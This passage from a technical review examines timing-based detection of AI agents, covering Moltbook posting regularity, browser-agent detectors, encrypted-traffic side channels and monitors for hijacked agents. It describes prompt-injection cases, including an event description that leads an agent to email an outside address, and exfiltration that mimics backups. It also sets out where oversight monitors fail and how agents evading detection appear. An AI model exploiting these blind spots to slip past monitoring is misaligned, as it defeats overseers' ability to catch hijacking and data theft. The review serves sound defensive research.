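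The disagreement matters here because both mechanisms could operate in software. An agent that starts on a timer, takes several actions and then stops works in sessions. An agent that works through a list of tasks in order of urgency could leave some of them waiting for a long time. So even if all people act in bursts, an account that does so could still belong to a program.

### The CV test on Moltbook

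Li used the regularity of posting to estimate how much of Moltbook's activity came from autonomous agents. Most agents there run on the open-source harness OpenClaw, whose "heartbeat" wakes them at set intervals. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make those intervals less even. The test uses the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between posts, which rises as the gaps become more uneven.

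Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and calculated a CV for each account with at least five posts. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. Li excluded comments because agents often comment in reaction to others. Li classified accounts with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CV above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the classifiable accounts, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 percent were ambiguous. The median CV was 1.08.

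Li then traced six topics that had made headlines to the first account to post about each. Claims of consciousness, a joke religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts whose CV was above 1.0. None of the six began with a clearly regular account. Li concluded that people had staged much of what the media took for spontaneous AI behaviour.

This reasoning assumes that a scheduled agent posts almost every time it wakes. But OpenClaw agents wake to look at the site and then decide whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly even intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of intervals until its next post has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

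CV = √(1 − p).

The CV is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts half the time has a CV of 0.71, so Li's test would classify it as ambiguous, even though its timer is perfectly regular and no person is involved.

Skipping at random cannot raise the CV above 1, so it cannot explain Li's human-influenced group, but bursts can. If an agent acts k times in quick succession each time it wakes, most of its gaps are close to zero and one in every k is long, which gives a CV of about √(k − 1). The table also includes an agent on a computer that its owner switches off at night.

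| What a scheduled agent does | CV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every time it wakes | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts 9 times out of 10 | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| Posts half the time | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts one time in four | 0.87 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every 2 hours by day, with a 10-hour gap each night | 0.88 | Ambiguous |
| Acts 3 times in quick succession at each waking | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
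| Acts 5 times in quick succession at each waking | 2.00 | Human-influenced |

The test can also mistake a person for a program, since someone who posts at about nine every morning has a CV close to zero. Short records cause errors too. An account with five posts has only four gaps, and if it posts completely at random, its CV will still be below 0.5 about 20 percent of the time, or 13 percent with the other common formula for the standard deviation. With ten posts, the chance is at most about 3 percent. Some of Li's autonomous accounts may therefore have had no schedule at all. When Li extended the data from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be. This alone lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, but new accounts with regular timing offset almost all of the drop.

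### How often the agents woke

Published studies give different lengths for the heartbeat. Li gives a minimum of four hours between visits to Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw's timer fires every 30 minutes by default, and quotes Moltbook instructions telling agents to check the site if 30 minutes have passed. The instructions changed several times in the site's first weeks, and owners could choose their own intervals, so each figure may have been right for some agents at some time.

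Li's results are hard to reconcile with a four-hour heartbeat. An agent that woke every four hours and posted once each time would post six times a day, but the accounts that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. Posting twice per waking would come close to that rate, but it would make the gaps between posts uneven. With a 30-minute heartbeat, an agent would reach 11.3 posts a day by posting at roughly one waking in four. If the agents chose those wakings at random, their CV would be about 0.87. The accounts with a CV below 0.5 probably followed some other schedule, such as an instruction to post every two hours.

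Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in 220,461 events across the whole site over 63.5 hours. The result was 0.03 on a scale where 0 means that events are spread evenly over the four-hour cycle and 1 means that they all fall at the same point in it. Individual agents could still have had a heartbeat, because thousands of agents with the same interval but different starting times would also produce an almost even stream.

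Agents run by researchers are a useful check because it is known who controls them. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) were scheduled to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week, which would have given each of them 504 sessions, but they completed about 400. Some sessions ran into server or rate limits, and the researchers restarted those by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. The agents followed a fixed list of steps and nobody dictated their posts, but technical problems and human maintenance still disrupted their timing.

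### Irregular but plainly automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected a longer record than Li, covering 40 days, 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. They measured the regularity of the 100 most active accounts that were still active near the end. Ninety-nine were irregular, with CVs well above 0.7. These accounts were also obviously automated. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

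The researchers attribute the irregularity to bursts, in which a program sends a batch of posts and comments within seconds and then sits idle. More than a quarter of the 545,833 gaps between these accounts' actions were shorter than one second. The researchers also found that the gaps did not fit a Poisson process. That test is less convincing because they pooled accounts with very different rates of activity, and such a mixture would fail even if each account's actions followed a Poisson process.

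This finding refutes the general rule that an irregular rhythm points to a person, but it does not directly overturn Li's numbers. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out and dropped gaps of less than a second, partly to avoid this kind of burst. Zerhoudi and colleagues also chose the busiest accounts, which are probably not typical. Lewis describes Li's scale more cautiously, with regular accounts as near-certain bots and irregular ones as likely humans. Given the 99 accounts, even calling an irregular account a likely human requires evidence other than the CV.

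### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or known to be under human control, so checked the CV classes against other evidence. In two comparisons, the classes had no significant association with promotional or otherwise suspicious content (P = 0.20) or with signs that an account's owner was fake, such as a Twitter account without followers (P = 0.42). Li interprets this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, especially as the content markers were crude, but the same results would be expected if the CV did not measure human influence at all.

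Li found that posts from irregular accounts were concentrated in groups of repetitive spam, and counts this as independent support. One group was 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma". But a script would explain identical posts at least as well as a person would.

The main evidence therefore comes from a shutdown of Moltbook. After security researchers found the site's database open to anyone, it went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that people came back first, as would be expected if the CV identifies them.

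A simpler explanation is that the shutdown itself left a very long gap in the record of any account that was active both before and after it. Suppose an agent posts exactly every two hours, except that one of its 20 gaps lasts 44 hours. That one gap raises its CV from 0 to 2.2, which is in Li's most irregular class. Li describes no step that removes this gap. Accounts that returned quickly would then look irregular because they had existed before the shutdown.

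This could also explain a contradiction in Li's results. A separate analysis measured the CV within three-day windows and found that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent just after it. In that analysis, Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed posting before people did, which contradicts the other conclusion. A three-day window that starts at the restart does not contain the long gap.

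It is unclear when the site was offline. Li's start and end times, 31 January at 17:35 and 3 February at 13:25, are about 68 hours apart, not 44. Li also counts 101 comments by the four scripted accounts on 2 February, which falls between those times. The archive that Eziz used has no comments from the morning of 31 January to the early hours of 2 February, but it has 38,166 posts from that period. Only the first seven hours of that period came before Li's shutdown began, and to make all those posts in seven hours, agents would have had to post at about three times the peak daily rate that Li reports.

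People may well have staged many of Moltbook's most famous posts. The open database let anyone post as any agent, and it showed that about 17,000 people were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. But this evidence comes from the security breach, not from when the accounts posted. Li's 54.8 percent is the share of accounts that posted irregularly, and nobody has shown how many of those had a person directing them.

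### Pauses for thought in a web browser

A finer test of the same idea measures the pauses within a single session. An agent using a website has to wait while its model reads the page and plans, but can then carry out several actions quickly. The gaps between its actions should therefore fall into two clusters, one below a second and one above. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) designed several measures to capture this cycle of pausing, thinking and acting.

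The researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated the Chrome browser. Its ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in and reading Wikipedia. They compared these sessions with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots off websites) and with simulated data for conventional bots.

Detectors with only two categories, people and bots, did badly. One neural network classified 39.1 percent of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added agents as a third category, three detectors identified every agent session in the test data without labelling any person or conventional bot as an agent. The researchers got the same result with each of ten random divisions of the data.

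The researchers then removed the detector's 17 behavioural measures one at a time, always dropping the one that mattered least. Four of the measures described the pause-think-act cycle: the variance of the gaps, how clearly the gaps formed two clusters, the share of actions in bursts and the time to the first action. All four were gone after ten removals, and the detector still found every agent.

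The two measures left were how often the browser reported mouse movements and how much the length of clicks varied. Both involve timing, but they reflect Playwright, the software Claude used to control the browser, rather than how long the model thinks. Playwright can send a click straight to a page without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces, and its clicks all last almost the same length of time. Wang and colleagues found something similar for typing, where the gaps between keys came mostly from constants in an agent's code.

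The longer pauses may still carry information, because the removals show only that they added nothing to a detector that was already perfect. The classifier built by Lugoloobi and colleagues, which had the harder job of telling 14 models apart in the same harness, relied heavily on such pauses. But the control software gives a much easier signal for separating agents from people on a website.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested the detector on a further 1,274 sessions in which agents imitated human behaviour at four levels of sophistication. The detector still recognised all of them, because the imitation changed how the cursor moved and how long the agent waited but not how the control software produced events. The result covers one model and one kind of control software, and the researchers do not expect it to hold for agents that operate a computer in other ways.

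The perfect scores also rest on less evidence than they appear to. The researchers report no misses in 22,990 predictions, but these come from scoring the same 2,299 sessions ten times, and the detector had trained on some of the 1,025 undisguised sessions among them. A detector can also find every agent by raising too many alarms. The one that used only the straightness of the cursor's path found every agent at every level of disguise because it labelled everybody an agent, and only a third of its alarms were right.

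A remaining weakness is that the people and the agents did different tasks. Someone solving a CAPTCHA uses only the mouse, while Claude also typed and scrolled. The researchers repeated the test without the measures that depend on typing or scrolling, and the detector still found every agent. They have not yet compared agents with people doing the same tasks.

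## What packet timing reveals in encrypted traffic

Lugoloobi and colleagues timed agents from inside a web page, where every click and key press is visible. An observer on the network sees only packets, and encryption usually hides what is in them. Security researchers have long studied what such an observer can still infer, and have developed methods to find attackers who hide behind other people's computers, infected machines that report to a remote controller, and people who visit a particular website. More recently, researchers have applied similar methods to the traffic of language models and agents.

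### What encryption leaves visible

TLS, the encryption used by https websites, protects most of an agent's traffic to its model provider and to websites. An observer can still see the time, size and direction of each packet, and the network addresses of the two computers. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. If a server sends its reply one word at a time, an observer can therefore estimate the length of each word. The two computers also exchange some details in plain text when a connection opens, usually including the server's name.

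Recording every packet takes a lot of storage, so network monitors often keep only flow records. A flow is the set of packets that share a pair of addresses, a pair of port numbers and a protocol. Its record typically holds the start and end times and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. Some records also summarize packet sizes and the time gaps between packets. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) used software that computes 57 such measurements per flow. The software ended a flow after two minutes without a packet, and started a new record after 30 minutes even if packets kept coming.

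These summaries include the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, which are enough to calculate a CV, but not the order of the gaps. The two-minute limit also affects which waits are recorded. If the connection remained open, the typical 1.4-minute wait for a user would stay inside a flow and raise its standard deviation. A 20-minute wait would fall between two flows and appear in neither record, although an analyst could still calculate it from their start and end times.

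### Linking the two halves of a relayed session

An attacker can hide by logging in to a computer they have already compromised and attacking the real target from there. The connection to the target then shows only the address of that computer, which security researchers call a stepping stone. In *Detecting Stepping Stones*, Zhang and Paxson (2000) used only timing to look for pairs of connections that carried the same session. They reasoned that when a person resumes typing after a pause, both connections should become active again at almost the same moment.

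The method treated a connection as idle after half a second without new data. About 25 percent of keystroke packets come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6 percent come at least ten seconds after. Two idle periods coincided if they ended within 80 milliseconds of each other. The method divided the number of coincidences by the smaller of the two connections' idle period counts and required a result of at least 0.3. For example, if one connection has 40 idle periods and the other has 55, at least 12 must coincide.

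A monitor that compares thousands of connections will find many coincidences by chance, so Zhang and Paxson required several coincidences in a row, with the same connection becoming active first each time. When they searched Berkeley traffic for sessions relayed through more than one computer, requiring four coincidences in a row instead of one reduced the number of false alarms from 2,486 to zero.

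Much of the traffic at the time was unencrypted, so the researchers could check their timing results by looking for identical lines of text in two connections. In a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the text search found 23 relayed pairs among 3,831 connections. The timing method found 21 of these and raised no false alarms. The two it missed lasted only 15 and 34 seconds. In a busier sample from the University of California at Berkeley, the timing method missed five of the 47 pairs that the text search found, but it found 32 genuine pairs that the text search had missed.

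The method requires observing both connections, but it doesn't require an earlier recording of the attacker. Zhang and Paxson monitored a site's link to the internet. A session relayed through the site crosses that link twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. If the two connections share no link, the analyst needs two observation points and must allow for differences between their clocks.

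Delay in the relay blurs the match, but only up to a point. Suppose that the relay passes on everything it receives within D seconds and adds nothing of its own. If N₁(t) is the number of characters that have reached the relay by time t, and N₂(t) is the number that have left it, then

N₁(t − D) ≤ N₂(t) ≤ N₁(t).

If D is ten seconds, the gaps between keystrokes may no longer match at all. But if the typist takes a 20-minute break, the outgoing connection must still be silent for at least 19 minutes and 50 seconds. Over periods much longer than D, traffic on the two connections has to rise and fall together, and a long session gives the analyst more such periods to compare. People tolerate only a short delay while they type, which keeps D small. Software can work with much longer delays, so the bound is probably less useful for agents.

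The bigger difficulty was that most relayed sessions were harmless. Berkeley alone had more than 100 a day, virtually all legitimate. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. Agents would probably make this worse, since a harness routinely passes data from one computer to another. Timers can also produce false matches. Zhang and Paxson found two e-mail sessions that each sent data about once a second, and as the two drifted in and out of step, they looked like one relayed session.

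### Regular contact with a remote controller

Much malicious software contacts its operator's server at regular intervals to report that the infected computer is available and to collect instructions. Security researchers call this beaconing. An analyst can detect it from one observation point by looking for regular contacts, so they don't need a previous recording of the particular malware. They do need to observe the traffic over many intervals.

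A simple test uses the start times of successive flows. If these are t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the gaps are

dᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ,

and *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) treats a low standard deviation of the gaps as a sign of regular contact. Li's test of Moltbook accounts was much the same, except that it also divided by the mean. Missing records can easily upset both tests.

Other methods look for a repeating cycle. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each possible period. The method also shuffles the data to measure how strong a cycle can arise by chance, and uses autocorrelation to measure how closely the series resembles itself after a shift of one period. On a month of real campus traffic, it found 13,837 regularly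 contacted domain names. Of three older methods, the one in *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) found 10,841 and the other two found none.

Many devices on a campus share network addresses, which makes it hard to build a record for any single device. Zhang, Dong and colleagues instead pooled all contacts with each server, reasoning that the sum of several periodic signals is still periodic. This presumably works best when few devices contact the server, since the signals from thousands of unsynchronized timers would blur together, as the heartbeats on Moltbook may have done.

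Regular contact is also common in harmless software, such as programs that check for updates. The campus computers contacted more than 500,000 domain names a day, over 15,000 of them at regular intervals. The system then ranked the domains using other evidence, such as their history, and sent analysts about ten cases a day. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every 30 minutes and contacts its model provider would look like other harmless software that runs on a timer.

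Nguyen-Huu and colleagues measured how much information about regularity improves a trained classifier. They used traffic from 62 real incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulated attacks that criminals also use. With ordinary flow statistics, a classifier made of many decision trees had an F1 of 0.747, while calling every flow malicious would have scored 0.711. Adding nine measures of repeated contact raised the classifier's F1 to 0.856. One of the nine, the number of flows between two computers, partly reflected the size of the recording, and without it F1 was 0.803. A different tree-based classifier gained only 0.013 from all nine.

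Labeling every flow malicious scores so well because 55.1 percent of the flows were malicious. An infected computer contacts the same server repeatedly, so a few infections produce thousands of flows. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues counted each combination of computer, server and port only once per recording, the malicious share fell to 4.2 percent. On individual flows, the better classifier had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.88, which implies that it flagged about 19 percent of harmless flows. If it made errors at the same rates on these combinations, only about 17 percent of the combinations it flagged would be malicious.

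### Recognising websites

In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper visits each candidate website many times, records the packets and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then compares a stranger's traffic with those recordings. A page loads its text, images and scripts in a characteristic series of bursts, so one observation point near the user is enough.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) recounts that earlier researchers could identify websites even over Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide which site a person is visiting. Tor also packs data into units of a fixed size, which makes the direction and timing of packets more important. Early classifiers used measurements researchers chose by hand. Later ones, including the one in Rahman and colleagues' packet-timing study *Tik-Tok*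 (2020), learn directly from the sequence of packets and their times.

These methods do not always work as well outside the laboratory, where network conditions change and people visit sites that are not on the eavesdropper's list. Lugoloobi and colleagues found similar problems with agents when they changed the task or left a model out of the training data.

### Guessing what a conversation is about

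Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it, so the encrypted packets closely follow the model's output. McDonald and Bar Or describe several earlier attacks that exploited this. Weiss and colleagues (2024) worked out token lengths from packet sizes, then used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences with tokens of those lengths.

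Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that an eavesdropper could instead use timing to infer properties of the prompt or the reply. Many services speed up generation with techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. These techniques make predictable text arrive faster than unpredictable text.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a question. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random places to make every query unique, so that cached answers would not distort the timing. Their classifiers used only the sizes of the encrypted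 pieces and the time gaps between them. They tested the classifiers on phrasings of the target question that were not in the training data.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50 percent because nearly half of the queries were about money laundering. The table gives results for LightGBM, a classifier that builds decision trees much as XGBoost does.

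| Model | Timing alone | Size alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 59.5% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 72.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 77.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.9% | 74.5% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Average of all 28 models' scores | 70% | 89% | 90% |

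Timing alone was clearly better than guessing for most models, but adding it to packet size usually helped little. With the best classifier and features for each model, 17 of the 28 scored above 97 percent, mostly because of packet sizes.

For Claude 3 Haiku and the three Gemini models in the test, however, timing was more informative than packet size. Their providers sent several tokens at a time, from about 6 for Claude to more than 50 for two of the Gemini models, so packet size no longer revealed the length of a single token. Timing therefore seems to matter most where something already obscures packet sizes. Combining timing with size also helped most in such a case, raising the score for Claude by ten points.

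An eavesdropper on a real network would have to find a few target conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the targets for 17 models with no false alarms. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, and their data cannot establish it. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been test cases and none had raised an alarm, the true false positive rate could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and if a classifier found 20 percent of the targets, only about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. However, classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who saw several conversations by the same person could combine the evidence.

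McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message, as the internet company Cloudflare had done after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the attack's score using both timing and size from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. The researchers judge that the attack probably no longer poses a practical risk with current techniques.

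Padding changes the sizes of packets but not when they arrive, and McDonald and Bar Or think timing accounts for some of the information that still leaks. They also simulated sending tokens in groups of five, which lowered the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by 3.5 points and worked better for most other models. Mixing in dummy packets lowered the GPT-4o mini score by 4.8 points, but this typically doubles or triples traffic.

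### Which model, which agent and which task

Pouryousef and colleagues compared timing with other features on a different problem, identifying the model from its encrypted replies. They put 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for 60,000 conversations. All ten were fairly small open models run on the researchers' own server, so the data provide little evidence about how well timing patterns are preserved over long internet connections.

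They summarised each conversation with 168 measurements in six groups. For each group, the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that used only that group and of one that used the other five. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Group of measurements | Only this group | Everything except this group |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
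| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| All six groups | 95.7% | |

A burst here is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. Removing the timing group made no difference because the burst measurements also contain timing information, including how long each burst lasted and how far apart the bursts were. The last column therefore understates the importance of timing, but the 66.5 percent fairly measures what the timing group achieves by itself.

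Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much information each measurement gives about which model is in use. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits. The gaps between packets in a reply provided 1.68 bits, roughly enough to narrow ten candidates down to three, while the number of bytes per burst provided 3.02 bits. The typical gap varied by model from 19 to 52 milliseconds, but the models' ranges overlapped.

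The burst sizes may depend more on the server than on the model. For each model, the size of the smallest burst in a reply varied little between conversations, which the researchers suggest could reflect how the serving software starts or ends a stream. They conclude that the fingerprint identifies the whole deployed system, much as the fingerprints from inside web pages identified a combination of model and harness.

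Timing was more useful for identifying the kind of prompt a user had sent. The researchers held the model fixed and tried to tell from the reply which of six kinds of prompt it answered, such as a request for a summary or for code. Using timing alone, the classifier was right 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. No other single group of measurements did as well. Packet size reached 49.1 percent, and all the reply measurements together reached 67.4 percent. The classifier most often confused coding with mathematics, whose replies had very similar gaps.

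Agents leave a richer pattern, because they pause for tools and return files and images as well as text. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded the traffic between users and specialised agents. An agent that drew a picture, for example, first sent a written description, then paused, then sent a large burst of data. Their system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in successive slices of time and classifies the result with a neural network. This combines timing with volume, and they report no score for timing alone.

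AgentPrint recognised five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with a macro-F1 of 0.866. When the traffic included agents absent from the training data, the median F1 stayed above 0.80. AgentPrint used prompts designed to make each agent use its special functions. When an e-mail assistant answers a casual question about health, its traffic may look like any other chatbot's, so performance on everyday use could well be lower.

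The researchers then tried to infer a person's occupation from their choice of agents. Someone who often uses a debugging agent, for example, is probably a programmer. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and had the system name the three most likely groups for each user. Random guesses would include the right group 25 percent of the time if the groups were equally common. The system's three guesses included the right group for 73.9 percent of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9 percent of simulated users across all 923 occupations in the data. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1 percent, based on which agents they preferred to use.

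Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents rather than single agents. The teams worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. Every agent ran on the same small model, so differences between models could not reveal the task. With all measurements, a classifier identified the task about 86 percent of the time. Without packet sizes and byte counts, using only timing, pauses and the direction and progress of the exchange, it was right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 percent, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when a classifier trained on one form of organisation was tested on the other.

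### A pattern that outsiders can read too

A company could monitor its network traffic for these regularities to check that its agents are doing the expected work. An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's wireless network could also use them to learn what the agents are doing. If the agent is a commercial product, an outsider can collect training data by using it. Padding and similar measures hide the pattern from the company as well as from outsiders.

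The conflict is much smaller when the company also controls the harness, because padding the network traffic does not change the times in the harness log. Timing the encrypted traffic is mainly useful to a defender who cannot access the log or does not trust it.

None of the studies of language models and agents tried to detect whether someone had hijacked a known agent. McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify a topic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to identify an agent, its behaviour and its user's occupation, and Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify a model, a kind of prompt and a task. One of the six kinds of prompt that Pouryousef and colleagues used was "adversarial requests", but the researchers sent these directly to a chat model. They were not instructions that an outsider had hidden in something an agent read.

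Even those requests would be hard to pick out in practice. In a test where one prompt in six was adversarial, the classifier found 71 percent of them, and 66 percent of its alarms were right. This implies that it flagged about 7 percent of the other prompts. At the same rates, if only one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, about 1 percent of its alarms would be right.

Ordinary changes can also alter the pattern substantially. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt without changing its meaning, accuracy in recognising the model fell from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. A test for hijacking would have to compare the same agent on the same tasks with and without the attack, and find a larger difference than harmless changes of wording produce.

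## Whether hijacking or data theft changes an agent's rhythm

An overseer might hope to notice hijacking or data theft from the gaps between an agent's actions. This hope rests on four premises:

1. A hijacked agent does different work.
2. Different work changes the gaps between its actions.
3. The change is larger than the agent's ordinary variation.
4. The alarm is right often enough for someone to act on it.

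Premises can hold for one kind of attack and fail for another, so it helps to test them on contrasting cases. A hijacked agent might make a single malicious call that fits its task, such as opening the wrong file. It might instead run a loop of many calls, such as uploading a folder one file at a time, or leak a little data every day for weeks. A harmless agent might go into a retry storm, repeating a failing action hundreds of times.

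### The case for a timing alarm

A planted instruction does no damage until the agent acts on it through its tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) therefore treats the record of tool calls as a natural place to look for evidence. That record usually already includes timestamps, which take up almost no space and can be used even where encryption or privacy rules hide the contents of the calls. An attacker can also reword an instruction to get past a text filter, but carrying it out still takes time.

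*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) gives timing an explicit role. It describes a monitor that would sit between an agent and its tool servers and look for attacks made up of calls that each seem harmless. For example, an agent might list its tools, read the machine's stored credentials, read its remote-login settings and then post the results to an outside address.

The monitor would turn each call into 20 numbers. Three concern timing: the gap since the previous call, the recent rate of calls and the age of the session. Narayan and colleagues reason that rapid bursts are typical of automated attacks. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, would use the numbers to assign each call to one of six stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Five rules would then raise alarms when the stages followed a suspicious pattern.

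ChainWatch is a design that nobody has reported running. Narayan and colleagues found no benchmark with suitable sessions, so they traced five attack scenarios through the design by hand, using illustrative values. The alarm rules concern the order of the calls and what they touch. One rule flags "rapid acceleration", which it defines as a jump of two or more stages, not as a number of seconds. Timing could affect an alarm only by changing the stage the model assigns to a call, and none of the five walk-throughs mentions the gap between calls or their rate.

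The tempo of the GTG-1002 campaign was good evidence that software was doing the work, but an agent is software even when it is working normally. A burst of calls from an agent is much less surprising, and so weaker evidence of hijacking or data theft, than the same burst from an account that is supposed to belong to a person.

### Whether a hijacked agent does different work

Many hijacked agents depart from their task. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model plan which tools each user's request should need, sometimes specifying an order or permitted values. Ordinary software then compared the agent's calls with the plan.

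In one task, a user asked who else was invited to a networking event. The event's description contained an instruction to email an outside address, and the agent obeyed. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit flagged the email. Across all attacked runs, 80.6 percent of checks on malicious calls found the call outside the plan or out of order.

Harmless agents departed from their plans too. At least 15 percent of harmless tasks needed a tool the plan had left out. The full audit, which also checked the values and the order of calls, flagged 40 percent of harmless tasks.

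Other attacks don't change the agent's sequence of actions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 harmless ones from the RAS-Eval benchmark. The attacks changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. If an attacker swaps one file path for another, the agent opens the wrong file but still makes a single call to do it.

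Zavrak broke down one test run's results by type of attack. The detector, which read the text of the calls and their results, found 87 percent of the sessions in which both the input and the output had changed, but only 37 percent (21 of 57) of those in which the input alone had changed. An overseer with only timestamps would have even less information, because opening one file usually takes about as long as opening another of similar size.

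An agent uploading data in a loop is plainly doing different work from one fixing a bug. So is an agent in a retry storm, even though it hasn't been hijacked. A slow leak changes the work less, adding only one or two unusual calls a day to a great many normal ones.

### From different work to different gaps

Extra calls create extra gaps, but these need not be unusually long or short. Most of the time in a typical step is spent generating the reply, not running the tool, and sending an email probably takes about as long as looking up a contact. A planted instruction might lengthen a gap by making the model reason for longer before it acts, or shorten one by spelling out exactly what to do.

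A loop has a much larger effect, but a poor choice of measure can hide it. Suppose a session has 25 calls, and the 24 gaps between them have a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 40, for a CV of 2. The agent then spends 20 minutes uploading 200 files, one every six seconds. Over the whole session, the mean gap falls to 7.5 seconds and the standard deviation to 13.8. Because both fall by similar proportions, the CV only drops to 1.84.

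An overseer who looked only at the latest 50 gaps would find a CV of 0 and could easily see the loop. But the useful evidence here is mostly the number of calls, which has risen from 25 to 225 and would reveal the loop without any timing data.

The calculation gives the same result if the agent spends those 20 minutes retrying a failed edit. Long runs of retries do occur, and the open model Gemma, for example, made thousands of failed edits.

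*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about AI agents that employees run without permission, gives a sharper example of two activities with the same rhythm. It pairs an agent with a harmless "behavioural twin" that runs the same script in the same shell, connects to the network in the same pattern, and differs only in the remote service it contacts. A detector that ignores which service each one contacts must flag both or neither. Data theft can also have a twin, since an upload to a thief's server can have exactly the same gaps as a backup to the company's own storage.

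Where the timing is recorded also affects what an overseer can see. If a single script uploaded all 200 files, the agent's log would contain one call, perhaps a long one, while the network record would contain a burst of uploads.

### Whether the change stands out

In a session of 25 calls, one extra call of average length adds about 4 percent to the running time. Even the steadiest task that Bühler and colleagues repeated varied by more than that from run to run, so an overseer could not reliably attribute such a difference to an extra call.

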